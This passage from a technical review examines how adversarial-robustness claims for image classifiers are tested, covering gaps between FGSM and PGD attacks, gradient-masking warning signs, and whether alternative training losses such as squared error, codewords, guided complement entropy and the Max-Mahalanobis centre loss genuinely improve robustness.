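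γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x) |

By the same subtraction, the loss that FGSM reaches on L is at most 2γ below the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, Qin and colleagues found that γ for cross-entropy was on the order of 0.1 in networks trained against PGD with four or more steps, and on the order of 10 in networks trained against one or two. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above 2.3 guarantees a wrong prediction. FGSM is therefore informative about most pictures in the first group of networks, where it can miss by about 0.2, but about none in the second, where it can miss by about 20.

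The measured γ is not a guarantee either, because Qin and colleagues searched for the maximum with 50 steps of PGD, and that search can fail for the same reasons an attack can.

### Overshooting, and picking the wrong corner

A classifier with a single input shows how FGSM can go wrong on a perfectly smooth surface. Let the margin be

m(δ) = 0.2 − δ + δ²,  with δ between −1 and 1

At δ = 0 the margin has slope −1, so increasing δ initially lowers it. FGSM jumps to δ = 1, where the margin is back at 0.2 and the image is still classified correctly. Two steps of 0.25 reach δ = 0.5, where the margin is −0.05 and the prediction is wrong.

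| δ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.2 | 0.0125 | −0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.2 |

Here β is 2, so the bound allows FGSM to miss by as much as 2. It misses by only 0.25, but that is enough to make it fail when a successful change exists within the budget. FGSM succeeds for every budget between about 0.28 and 0.72, including half the budget used here, and fails for larger ones, even though a larger budget still permits all the smaller changes. When an attack gets worse as its budget grows, this suggests that it is missing adversarial examples.

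With more than one pixel, FGSM can also move toward the wrong corner of the cube. Suppose the margin is 0.2 − 0.1a − 0.05b + 0.3ab, where a and b are the changes to two pixels and each may lie between −1 and 1. At the original picture, increasing either pixel lowers the margin, so FGSM increases both, and the margin rises to 0.35. An attack with steps of 0.25 also increases both at first, but after one step the gradient for b has changed sign, so the attack then increases a and decreases b. Its fourth step reaches a = 1 and b = −0.5, where the margin is −0.025. A smaller FGSM step would not make the margin negative in this example, because the margin never falls below 0.18 while the two pixels increase together.

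*Bridging the Performance Gap between FGSM and PGD Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that, in real networks, the FGSM and PGD attack directions become identical as the curvature along the FGSM direction approaches zero.

### The size of the gap in real networks

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) used a budget of 4 to attack a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. FGSM left 38.0% accuracy, but PGD left only 0.5% with 7 steps and 0.2% with 20. They then trained the same network for 20 more epochs (passes through the training set) on attacked pictures, which sharply reduced its curvature. After that, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM, 57.2% under 7-step PGD and 56.9% under 20-step PGD.

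The gap between one step and twenty shrank from 37.8 points to 4.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, since a simple attack does nearly as well as an elaborate one on the more robust network. The measured benefit of the extra training is 23 points under FGSM but almost 57 under 20-step PGD. FGSM's error depends on the network's curvature, so it doesn't cancel out when two networks, or two training losses, are compared. Here it hid most of a real improvement, but it can just as easily create a false one.

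Curvature can also bring adversarial examples closer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic and ask how far, in ℓ2 distance, a picture must move before the loss reaches the threshold for a mistake. When the direction of greatest curvature is the gradient's own direction, the distance is exactly

(G/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/G²) − 1)

where G is the length of the gradient, ν the curvature, and c how far the loss starts below the threshold. With G and c both equal to 1, a flat surface gives a distance of 1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. The gradient at the original picture is the same in both cases. A high-curvature network can therefore be both harder for FGSM to judge and easier to fool.

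Something similar to the overshoot in the one-dimensional example happens in practice. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) plotted the average loss of CIFAR-10 networks against the size of the FGSM step. The loss rose steadily for a network trained on PGD images but not for one trained on FGSM images, so a larger step could harm the second network less than a smaller one. FGSM training can produce extreme curvature in the loss. In one experiment in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), the curvature was about 100 times that from PGD training. Several training penalties aim to prevent such curvature.

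### What each result allows one to conclude

If FGSM finds an allowed change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it, the classifier is vulnerable at that picture, however crude the attack.

If a classifier still labels an image correctly after FGSM, a single-step attack, that is very little evidence that it would withstand a multi-step attack, unless there is a trustworthy bound on the curvature of the loss. Stochastic activation pruning, a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network, was originally tested with only a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each of many steps and reduced the defense's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Much of the problem with the original test was the randomness, which makes any single gradient unreliable. Athalye and colleagues reject limits on an attacker's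 time, even though a real attacker could lack the time for so many steps. They argue that a defense that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second.

If one step succeeds where many steps fail, the multi-step attack is at fault, because the single step has already found an adversarial picture within the budget. The classifier need not be at fault. In the one-dimensional example, an attack with steps of 0.4 starts at 0, moves to 0.4, overshoots to 0.8, and then alternates between those two points. The margin is −0.04 at 0.4 and 0.04 at 0.8. A program that returns only the final picture would therefore report success after one step and failure after twenty, even though it reached an adversarial picture ten times. Keeping the picture with the lowest margin found so far would fix this.

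FGSM and PGD are best compared image by image. PGD may fool the classifier on far more images overall and still fail on some where FGSM succeeds, which the two accuracy figures alone would not show.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is relying on misleading gradients. Most of them follow from the fact that giving an attacker more options cannot make the best available attack less effective. If the measured attack's success rate drops when the attacker has more options, that attack was not the best available.

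The first sign on the list is that one-step attacks outperform iterative ones. Athalye and colleagues suggest that the iterative attack is probably stuck at a local optimum, where no small step improves it.

Another sign is that a black-box attack beats a white-box one. An attacker who has the weights can always ignore them and run the black-box attack, so having them should never make an attack weaker. This happened with thermometer encoding, a defense that replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against its developers' white-box attack, but adversarial images made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues then designed a white-box attack to get past the encoding, which reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

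An attack with no effective limit on the perturbation should succeed on every picture. If each pixel may take any value, the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a truck, and a classifier that still labeled it "cat" would be useless. Any remaining accuracy means that the attack is failing to find misclassified pictures that exist.

If a gradient attack finds no adversarial images, random sampling should not find any either. In the one-dimensional example it would, since 22% of the allowed interval gives a wrong prediction. With thousands of pixels, random noise is a very weak attack because its effects on the score mostly cancel. For a linear score with 3,072 weights of equal size, noise drawn uniformly from the cube typically shifts the score by about one hundredth as much as FGSM does. If random sampling succeeds where a gradient attack fails, the gradient must be leading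 that attack away from adversarial images that are easy to find. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing at least 100,000 random points for this test.

A larger budget should produce more successes, because the larger cube contains the smaller one and every adversarial picture in the smaller cube remains available. FGSM breaks this rule in the one-dimensional example when the budget grows from 0.5 to 1.

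A sign of this kind shows that some attack underperformed, but the absence of such signs is much weaker evidence that gradients aren't masked. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case of masking. Papers proposing defenses have nevertheless treated the absence of these signs as proof. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that iterative attacks beat single-step ones and that white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and infers that the defense doesn't obfuscate gradients. This doesn't follow, because a masked network can easily have 60% accuracy under FGSM, 50% under PGD and 10% under a better attack.

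*Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) runs all five checks. Accuracy was 76.31% after one step of PGD and 43.65% after twenty. It was 59.17% on adversarial pictures transferred from another network, and 0% with an unlimited budget. Raising the budget from 8 to 16, 32 and 64 lowered accuracy from 43.65% to 10.70%, 0.49% and 0%. Random sampling found no adversarial examples, but it used only 100 points per picture, a thousandth of the suggested number. These results rule out the more obvious failures, but they don't show whether the true accuracy at a budget of 8 is 43% or 35%.

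*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) gives four counterexamples, defenses that did not clearly show any of the five signs even though earlier evaluations had overstated their robustness. According to the paper, one term of the attack loss can dominate the gradient and steer the attack in a poor direction. The attack still makes progress, so more steps and larger budgets help as expected, but it does not reach the worst-case images.

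### Weak attacks in 2018

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues at DeepMind reached similar conclusions around the same time as Athalye and colleagues, using different tools. Their paper, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), distinguishes the true adversarial risk, which is the average loss at the worst allowed pictures, from the surrogate risk that a particular attack measures. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack.

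Obscurity was estimated with SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients from the network. SPSA randomly adds a small amount to each pixel or subtracts it, compares the resulting margin with the margin after the opposite changes, and averages thousands of these comparisons to choose a direction to move. Because it measures changes over a finite distance, it can detect the general slope where the exact gradient reflects only a tiny local irregularity.

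One target was PixelDefend, which shifts each input image towards the patterns of the training set before classifying it. The strongest attack in its original evaluation used FGSM images computed on the undefended network. When Uesato and colleagues replicated that attack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, accuracy was 75%. SPSA against the complete system reduced it to about 10%, though they tested only 100 images because the attack requires so much computation. On ImageNet, with a budget of only 2, the accuracy of a denoising network that had won a 2017 defense competition also fell, from 75% to 0%. Ordinary PGD was enough to cause this drop once it followed the gradient through both the denoiser and the classifier.

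Uesato and colleagues chose these defenses because they suspected obscurity, so the collapses don't show how common the problem was. They also tested a network trained on PGD pictures. It kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and only 0.2% of pictures withstood PGD but not SPSA. They took this as tentative evidence that PGD is close to optimal on such networks. A year later Qin and colleagues showed that stronger attacks were possible. On one adversarially trained network, a 200-step attack with 20 restarts reduced accuracy to 53.96%, while attacking each wrong class in turn reduced it to 48.79%.

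None of these defenses replaced cross-entropy as the classifier's training loss. Their relevance is to the method of testing.

### Watching an attack step by step

Robust accuracy measures only the outcome of an attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, August 2026) examines whether the attack's intermediate steps reveal how robust a network is. The experiments use a small network with two convolutional layers and Fashion-MNIST, which contains 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Durgule trained one version of the network on clean pictures and two on an equal mix of clean and PGD losses, with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The robustness tests used 20-step PGD with three random starts.

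| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.1 | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| PGD, budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

Durgule then tracked the loss during single PGD runs on 3,000 pictures that each network had classified correctly. The two adversarially trained networks had almost the same loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 differed by 60 percentage points. Durgule concludes that a smooth, slowly rising loss is not a reliable measure of robustness.

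However, this comparison mixes two budgets. The loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks' robust accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect the curves to be similar. The 60-point gap occurs at a larger budget, which shows that a test at one budget may be a poor guide to robustness at a larger one.

Durgule favours another measure, steps-to-failure, the first PGD step at which the prediction becomes wrong. The network trained on clean pictures usually failed at the first step. The 0.1 network's failures were spread across the run, and many pictures survived all 20 steps on the 0.2 network. Durgule reads this as a clear separation between the three. But the share of pictures that survive every step is robust accuracy under that attack, so the measure partly contains the quantity it is supposed to predict. Judging by the accuracy figures, about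 85% of correctly classified pictures survive on one adversarially trained network and 89% on the other at a budget of 0.1, so any difference in when those two networks fail involves a small minority of pictures.

The gradient's direction is more informative about curvature. Durgule computed the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive steps, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Early in the attack, it averaged 0.758 on the 0.1 network and 0.198 on the 0.2 network. The 0.2 network, whose gradient turned more, was more robust at both budgets, so a rapidly turning gradient does not by itself prove false robustness.

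Durgule acknowledges the limits of using one dataset and one small architecture, and suggests repeating the tests with AutoAttack. The study also cannot show whether steps-to-failure would distinguish a robust network from one that masks its gradients, because all three networks were trained with cross-entropy and none was trained on single-step attacks.

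## Experiments that replace cross-entropy in ordinary training

The least compute-intensive way to test a new training loss is to train two copies of a network on clean images, one with cross-entropy and one with the new loss, and then attack both. If the new loss helped, it would provide robustness without the need to compute attacks during training. In most of these studies, the researchers who favour the loss also choose the attacks, and the choice of attack can change the result more than the choice of loss.

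### Squared error and random codewords

An early example is *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, by Sean Saito and Sujoy Roy. They noticed that published attacks had all been designed around softmax outputs and cross-entropy, and asked whether networks built differently would resist attacks better. They trained three versions of DenseNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, including one with softmax and cross-entropy and one with softmax and squared error.

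The third version changed the outputs and the targets as well. It had 128 outputs, which the tanh function kept between −1 and 1, and each class had a codeword of 128 random numbers as its target. Up to a constant factor, the loss was

L(x, y) = ‖f(x) − c(y)‖²

where f(x) is the list of outputs, c(y) is the codeword of the true class, and the nearest codeword gives the prediction. Any difference between the first two networks comes from the loss, but a difference between the second and third could come from the codewords, the tanh or the larger number of outputs.

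Saito and Roy used a library of standard attacks, adapted so that gradient attacks on the two squared-error networks used the gradient of squared error. The table gives accuracy at ε = 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, about three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. MIM, the momentum iterative method, is a version of BIM that adds a running total of past gradients to each new one.

| Attack | Steps | Softmax, cross-entropy | Softmax, squared error | Codewords, squared error |
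|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.3% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| FGSM | 1 of 0.1 | 19.3% | 66.6% | 60.4% |
| BIM | 10 of 0.05 | 4.2% | 24.0% | 39.0% |
| MIM | 10 of 0.06 | 4.1% | 50.9% | 59.3% |
| PGD | 40 of 0.01 | 4.1% | 60.8% | 83.9% |

Judged by PGD alone, the codeword network appears far more robust than networks trained on PGD images. Those networks usually keep about half their accuracy at a third of this perturbation budget, while the codeword network seems to keep 84% without training on any attacked images.

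### Two multi-step attacks that disagree

BIM and PGD search the same cube and maximize the same loss. Both have more than enough steps to reach any corner, since a pixel can cross the cube, a distance of 0.2, in four BIM steps or twenty PGD steps. Their results differ by at most 0.1 points on the cross-entropy network, but by 36.8 and 44.9 points on the other two.

Each gap between accuracy under PGD and accuracy under BIM is a lower bound on the share of test images for which PGD missed an adversarial version within the budget. For the codeword network, BIM found a version that PGD missed on at least 44.9% of the images. The network's accuracy was also 23.5 points higher under PGD than under FGSM, which is the first of the warning signs described earlier. The gap between PGD and BIM is larger on Fashion-MNIST, where the codeword network keeps 80.2% accuracy under PGD and 8.9% under BIM.

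BIM's 39.0% is only an upper bound on the codeword network's true robust accuracy, and the table gives no lower bound above zero. BIM follows gradients of the same loss on the same network as PGD, so a loss surface that made PGD fail so badly could also weaken BIM. BIM's large steps may have carried it out of regions where small steps got stuck, but they also limit which perturbations it can reach. With steps of 0.05, a pixel can only end up at −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05 or 0.1 from its original value, unless it hits black or white on the way. Even the combined effect of these attacks is unknown, because the table gives only averages and not which images each attack fooled.

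The loss explains part of the difficulty. Its gradient is proportional to the difference between the output and the true codeword. After successful training, that difference is small and mostly accidental, so the attack's first step goes in a more or less arbitrary direction. Later steps move the output away from the right codeword, but the classifier makes a mistake only if the output ends up closer to a wrong one. Suppose the codeword for cat is (0.8, 0) and the codeword for dog is (−0.8, 0). For a picture of a cat, an output of (0.8, 0.9) has a loss of 0.81 and is still classified as cat, while an output of (−0.05, 0) has a lower loss, 0.72, and is classified as dog. An attacker who keeps the picture with the higher loss would therefore discard the one that fools the classifier.

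DeepFool, an attack with no fixed budget, gives another check. It repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and moves towards it. After up to 40 iterations it left 3.1% accuracy on the cross-entropy network, 6.1% on the softmax network trained with squared error, and 58.2% on the codeword network. Because DeepFool doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, the first two figures are not robust accuracies at any particular budget. The third can only be a failure of the attack, since every picture has an adversarial version when there is no limit. Raising the maximum from 10 iterations to 40 lowered the codeword network's accuracy only from 58.3% to 58.2%. Adversarial pictures that DeepFool made on the cross-entropy network left the codeword network with 61.7% accuracy, so access to the codeword network's weights had gained the attacker very little.

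Saito and Roy also tried their distance-based version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. It produced a chosen wrong label for 85.9% of CIFAR-10 images, up from 36.8% with the original attack. On MNIST, the success rate rose from 0.6% to 71.5%. Both attacks always succeeded against the cross-entropy network, and Saito and Roy interpreted the remaining gap as evidence of greater robustness. But this attack has no fixed budget either, so the gap again measures how often the attack fails.

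They also computed an upper limit on how much each convolutional layer can amplify a change in its input. The limits were up to three times smaller under squared error than under cross-entropy. A smaller limit would suggest greater robustness if the margins had stayed the same size, but a network can also lower the limit by shrinking its logits, which doesn't make any image harder to misclassify.

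### Guided complement entropy

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, aimed at the probability that a classifier gives to wrong classes. Let q(i) = p(i) / (1 − p(y)) be rival i's share of that probability. The entropy of the shares, H(q) = −Σ q(i) log q(i), measures how evenly the rivals divide it, and reaches its maximum of log(K − 1) when all K − 1 rivals are equal. The loss is

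L(x, y) = −p(y)^α · H(q) / log(K − 1),  with α = 1/3 in the robustness tests

The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, so minimising it would favour uneven shares. The sign used here matches the paper's explanation and plots. For the cat picture with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the loss is −0.73, and the lowest possible value is −1. Chen and colleagues reasoned that making the wrong classes equally probable would leave none of them close to the true class. The factor p(y)^α keeps the push towards equal probabilities weak until the network has begun to recognise the picture.

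On CIFAR-10, the loss reduced the clean error of a ResNet-56 from 7.99% to 7.18%. Chen and colleagues defined the attacks through the training loss and used a budget of 0.04.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Guided complement entropy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.76% | 41.22% |
| BIM, 10 steps | 0.25% | 19.59% |
| MIM, 40 steps | 0% | 15.44% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0% | 5.91% |

The apparent benefit is 26 points under FGSM but only 6 under PGD. Complement objective training, an earlier loss from some of the same researchers, shows the same pattern more clearly, with 33.62% under FGSM and 0% under MIM.

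Even the 6 points are doubtful, because increasing guided complement entropy does not reliably lead an attacker to a wrong prediction. The loss reaches its highest value, zero, whenever one wrong class has all the probability not given to the correct class. For a picture of a cat, probabilities of 0.99 for cat, 0.01 for dog and 0 for truck therefore give the highest possible loss even though the prediction is confident and correct, while probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 give a wrong prediction and a lower loss of −0.58.

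The gradient has the same defect. In the notation used earlier, where g(i) is the direction that raises rival i relative to the true class, the weight on g(i) is

p(y)^α · [α p(i) H(q) + q(i)(log q(i) + H(q))] / log(K − 1)

The first term in the brackets resembles cross-entropy and vanishes as the classifier grows confident. The second vanishes only when the rivals are equally probable, and it sums to zero over the rivals, so it raises some and lowers others. For a picture with p(cat) = 0.9999, where dog has 60% of the remainder and truck 40%, the first term is about 0.00001 for each rival, while the second is +0.097 for dog and −0.097 for truck. FGSM's step is then chosen almost entirely to make the picture more like a dog than a truck, and hardly at all to make it less like a cat. In a ten-class problem this must often raise the leading rival above the true class, or PGD would not have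 reached 5.91%, but an attacker who wanted the strongest attack would maximize a different loss.

About a third of the MNIST images also seem to be bad starting points for an attack, whatever the budget. When the budget rose from 0.2 to 0.3, accuracy under BIM fell only from 34.49% to 33.45%. Accuracy under PGD, which starts at a random point and took four times as many steps, fell from 9.55% to 2.22%. The paper's Carlini–Wagner attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.8%, but that attack has no fixed budget, so the result doesn't establish how robust the network is at 0.04.

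In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues used their loss, guided complement entropy, for the weight updates in adversarial training and kept cross-entropy for the attacks in both training and testing. Under PGD with the same budget of 0.04, accuracy was 41.57% with guided complement entropy and 41.50% with cross-entropy.

### Label smoothing and simplex targets

Label smoothing has a simpler version of the same problem. In the gradient of the smoothed loss, the weight on rival class i is p(i) − t(i), where t(i) is the small target for that class. Suppose the targets are 0.9 for cat and 0.05 each for dog and truck, and the network returns probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. The weights are then −0.02 for dog and −0.03 for truck. An attack that increases this loss lowers both rivals relative to cat, so its first step makes the correct prediction more secure. With ordinary cross-entropy,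 the weights are +0.03 and +0.02, so the attack raises both rivals relative to cat.

This can mislead an attack on any image where the network is more confident than its target. The attacker can easily avoid the problem by using plain cross-entropy, which gives a usable gradient on a network that fits its smoothed targets. With ten classes and a target of 0.91 for the true class, a network that fits its targets exactly has a gap of log 91, or about 4.5, between the true class's logit and each of the others, which is far too small to cause underflow.

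Simplex targets place the classes at points that are all equally far apart, such as the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes. When training drives cross-entropy low enough, the features of the last hidden layer tend towards this arrangement. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, therefore asked whether it would be better to impose this arrangement directly, by minimising the squared distance to each class's corner.

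Hu and colleagues' main argument for the robustness of squared error is a theorem about a very wide network with one hidden layer, in a regime where training behaves almost like fitting a linear model. If the images of two classes are separated by a positive distance, the decision boundary of such a network trained with squared error stays at least some positive distance from the data. This result concerns real changes to the input and involves no attack, so it is a better kind of evidence than accuracy under FGSM. But the guaranteed distance may be much smaller than any budget of interest, and practical image classifiers are deep networks with many classes. Hu and colleagues expect the result to carry over, and they report that squared error is noticeably more robust than cross-entropy on real images.

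The similar Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss trains the outputs for each class to follow a Gaussian distribution centered on that class's corner. With both losses, as with codewords, moving an output away from the right corner does not necessarily bring it closer to a wrong one, so the difference between the two distances is a better objective for an attacker.

### Losses found by search

TaylorGLO, which Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2021) analysed in *Effective Regularization Through Loss-Function Metalearning*, searches for a loss automatically. It writes the loss as a third-order polynomial in the label and the predicted probability, with eight adjustable parameters. An evolutionary algorithm generates sets of parameter values, trains a network briefly with each, and then generates new sets closer to those that gave the best accuracy on held-out images.

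The losses it finds discourage confident predictions. For one CIFAR-10 network, the paper reports the coefficients that determine how strongly the loss pushes each probability up or down. When the other nine classes are equally probable, training with these coefficients raises the true class's probability only until it reaches about 0.11, just above the 0.10 of a random guess, and lowers it beyond that point. Gonzalez and Miikkulainen prove that the family also contains a label-smoothed version of each of its losses.

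On CIFAR-10, two kinds of network withstood FGSM better when trained with the evolved losses than with cross-entropy, at every attack strength tested. If the attack used the gradient of the evolved loss, it would have had the label-smoothing problem on every image above the balance point. Even if it used the gradient of cross-entropy, the result would still cover only a single-step attack.

Gonzalez and Miikkulainen then made FGSM accuracy the goal of the search, and the resulting losses did even better under FGSM. This goal is risky because a loss surface that makes a single step overshoot can raise FGSM accuracy just as real resistance can. They explain the improvement by showing that accuracy falls more slowly when they perturb the trained weights. But robustness to weight changes differs from robustness to pixel changes, and a multi-step attack would have been a more direct test.

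### One attack loss for every network

A study from August 2026 removes one source of confusion. Majumdar, Deo and colleagues (2026), in *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem*, compared nine training losses and attacked every network with gradients of cross-entropy, whatever loss had trained it. Their own candidate was the S-divergence, a family of losses from robust statistics with two settings, β and λ. When λ is zero it becomes the density power divergence, whose usual form, apart from a constant, is

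Σⱼ p(j)^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β) p(y)^β

At β = 1 this loss is squared error minus 1, and as β approaches zero it approaches cross-entropy plus a constant. Raising β makes training less sensitive to wrong labels. It is less clear why this should help against adversarial examples, since the attacker alters test images after training.

For some losses it makes no difference whether the attack follows the training loss or cross-entropy. If a loss is a decreasing function h of p(y) alone, its gradient is

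∇ₓh = −h′(p(y)) · p(y) · ∇ₓCE

The factor in front of ∇ₓCE is positive, so the two losses' gradients have the same signs and FGSM produces the same image, unless rounding or underflow changes a sign. This applies to two of the losses in the comparison: mean absolute error, which equals 2(1 − p(y)), and generalised cross-entropy, (1 − p(y)^r)/r, with r between 0 and 1. Squared error, label smoothing, guided complement entropy and the S-divergence also depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes, so attacking them instead of cross-entropy can change the FGSM image.

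Majumdar and colleagues used small transformer networks, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, and perturbation budgets of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. On MNIST, generalised cross-entropy did best at the largest budget, followed by the S-divergence with 80.63% accuracy. That budget is about a tenth of the MNIST standard, which is 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope pictures of tissue, accuracy collapsed under every loss. Because FGSM is a weak attack, this negative result is the firmest in the comparison. The paper concludes that robust losses do not provide adversarial robustness without adversarial training.

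On DermaMNIST, a dataset of skin images, the network trained with the S-divergence had the highest accuracy under attack. But 66.88% of the test images belong to one class, so a classifier that always predicted that class would have a robust accuracy of 66.88% at any attack budget. Three of the nine losses produced networks that did this or nearly did, and the highest clean accuracy was only 73.32%. The clean comparison also slightly favours the S-divergence, because the paper chose the best of 17 combinations of settings for it using the same test accuracy that it then compared with the other losses.

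Using the same attack loss for every network makes the comparison more even, but the attack can still work better against some networks than others. Cross-entropy guides an attack less well when the network's logits are very large or very small, and different training losses produce logits of different sizes. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that they used only FGSM and recommend testing with PGD.

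### Prototypes and a limit on stretching

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) starts from a guarantee. If a picture's features φ(x) lie at distance d⁻ from the nearest wrong prototype and d⁺ from the right one, they can move by (d⁻ − d⁺)/2 without changing the prediction. If the network magnifies changes to the picture by at most a factor L, then no change smaller than (d⁻ − d⁺)/(2L) can alter the prediction. With distances of 0.5 and 0.1 and L = 0.032, the protected radius is 6.25 in ℓ2 distance. On MNIST, that would cover every change within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2.

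To encourage a small L, they add a penalty to cross-entropy. For each training picture x, the algorithm creates a neighbour x̃ by adding random noise, and the loss becomes

CE + λ Σ max(0, ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖² − L²‖x − x̃‖²)

The penalty checks only random directions, so it can miss the worst one, which an attacker looks for. After training with L = 0.032 and λ = 10, the network still exceeded the limit on 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The average stretch on MNIST was 0.028, but a linear map from 784 pixels to 16 features stretches the worst direction at least √(784/16), or seven, times as much as a typical random one. If the network is roughly linear over these distances, its true L is at least about 0.2, and the radius in the example shrinks from 6.25 to 1 or less. Khan and colleagues state that their results are empirical and that the guarantee does not hold for the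 trained networks.

They trained networks with and without the penalty and fitted three kinds of classifier to each: a linear layer, a support vector machine (a linear classifier that maximises its margin), and prototypes. On MNIST at a budget of 0.2, prototypes with the penalty kept about 81% accuracy under FGSM and 53% under 40-step PGD. All the networks without the penalty had accuracy at or near zero under PGD. The paper gives curves over 41 budgets instead of reporting a single favourable one.

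The evidence is weaker on colour images. The third attack, Carlini–Wagner, searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. On MNIST the penalty nearly doubled the average size of that change for the prototype classifier, from 1.57 to 2.93, but on CIFAR-10 the average was 0.194 with or without the penalty. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the ranking depends on which of the two gradient attacks is used. Prototypes with the penalty do best under FGSM at all but the smallest budgets, while the support vector machine does best under PGD wherever accuracy is still substantial. Khan and colleagues treat the FGSM results as their primary evidence on Imagenette because they varied little across different splits of the data. Low variation shows that the measurement is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the attack is close to the worst case, for which PGD is normally the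 better guide.

Attacks on linear layers and support vector machines used cross-entropy, while attacks on prototypes used the prototypes' own loss, which is based on the ratio (d⁺ − d⁻)/(d⁺ + d⁻). This ratio is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong, and it does not change if all distances grow by the same factor, so it is reasonable for an attacker to maximize it. Because the attacks differ, comparisons between classifier types are less certain than comparisons with and without the penalty.

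In preliminary experiments, Khan and colleagues computed attacks from the whole training loss, including the penalty, which made the networks appear much more robust than they were. The penalty does not affect the prediction, so its gradient steered the attacks away from changes that would cause misclassification. They call this an error and warn other researchers about it. Their final tests used one random start per attack and did not include AutoAttack.

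### Comparing two upper bounds

This kind of experiment can prove that a loss fails to protect a network. When PGD reduces accuracy to 5.91%, no later attack can show that the network is more robust than that. The experiment can also show that a particular attack, with particular settings, has become less effective, which may matter against an opponent who has only that attack.

Accuracy under an attack can't show by itself that one loss gives more robustness than another. BIM left 4.2% accuracy on the cross-entropy DenseNet and 24.0% on the one trained with squared error, but each figure is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst-case attack. The true values could be 1% and 20%, or zero for both, or the order could be reversed. Ranking the networks requires either a proven lower bound for the better one or good reason to believe that the attack comes equally close to the worst case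 on both. Changing the training loss makes the second condition doubtful, because it changes the surface the attack climbs.

More test pictures or repeated training runs would reduce the statistical error but wouldn't address this problem. A stronger attack could, especially if it is designed by someone with no stake in the defense. The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, the prototype conformity loss and logit pairing all did well at first in tests by their own proposers, and other researchers then attacked them again.

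## Independent re-tests of loss-based defenses

An independent re-test is a further attack on a defense by researchers with no stake in it, who use either the network its proposers released or a copy trained from scratch. Four papers from 2018 and 2020 re-tested several losses that had performed well in their proposers' tests. The best-documented case is the Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss, which Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*.

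### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

MMC assigns each class a fixed centre μ in the space of features. It penalises the squared distance from a picture's features φ(x) to the centre of its class:

MMC(x, y) = ½ ‖φ(x) − μ(y)‖²

The classifier predicts the class with the nearest centre. Pang and colleagues choose the centres before training and give them all the same length, 10 in their main experiments. They maximise the smallest angle between any two centres, which gives the same equally spaced arrangement as simplex targets. With ten classes and a length of 10, any two centres are 14.9 apart.

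Pang and colleagues based their argument for robustness on earlier theoretical work, which found that robust training can need many more images than ordinary training. New images are expensive, so they wanted to pack the features of existing ones more tightly, giving each image many close neighbours of its own class. Cross-entropy doesn't do this, because it depends only on differences between logits. It roughly controls how far an image's features lie from the boundary with the highest-scoring other class, but leaves them free to spread in other directions. The loss also keeps falling as the features move further from that boundary.

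Under MMC, features with a loss of C lie on a sphere of radius √(2C) around their centre, so a lower loss means a smaller space. Suppose a class has N training pictures, a share p(C) of them have a loss near C, and there are d features. The paper's second theorem says that the density of features is proportional to

N · p(C) / C^((d − 1)/2)

The exponent becomes (d − 2)/2 when we account for how the shell's thickness depends on C, but this hardly matters when d is large. With 22 features, halving the loss puts the same number of images into about a thousandth of the volume.

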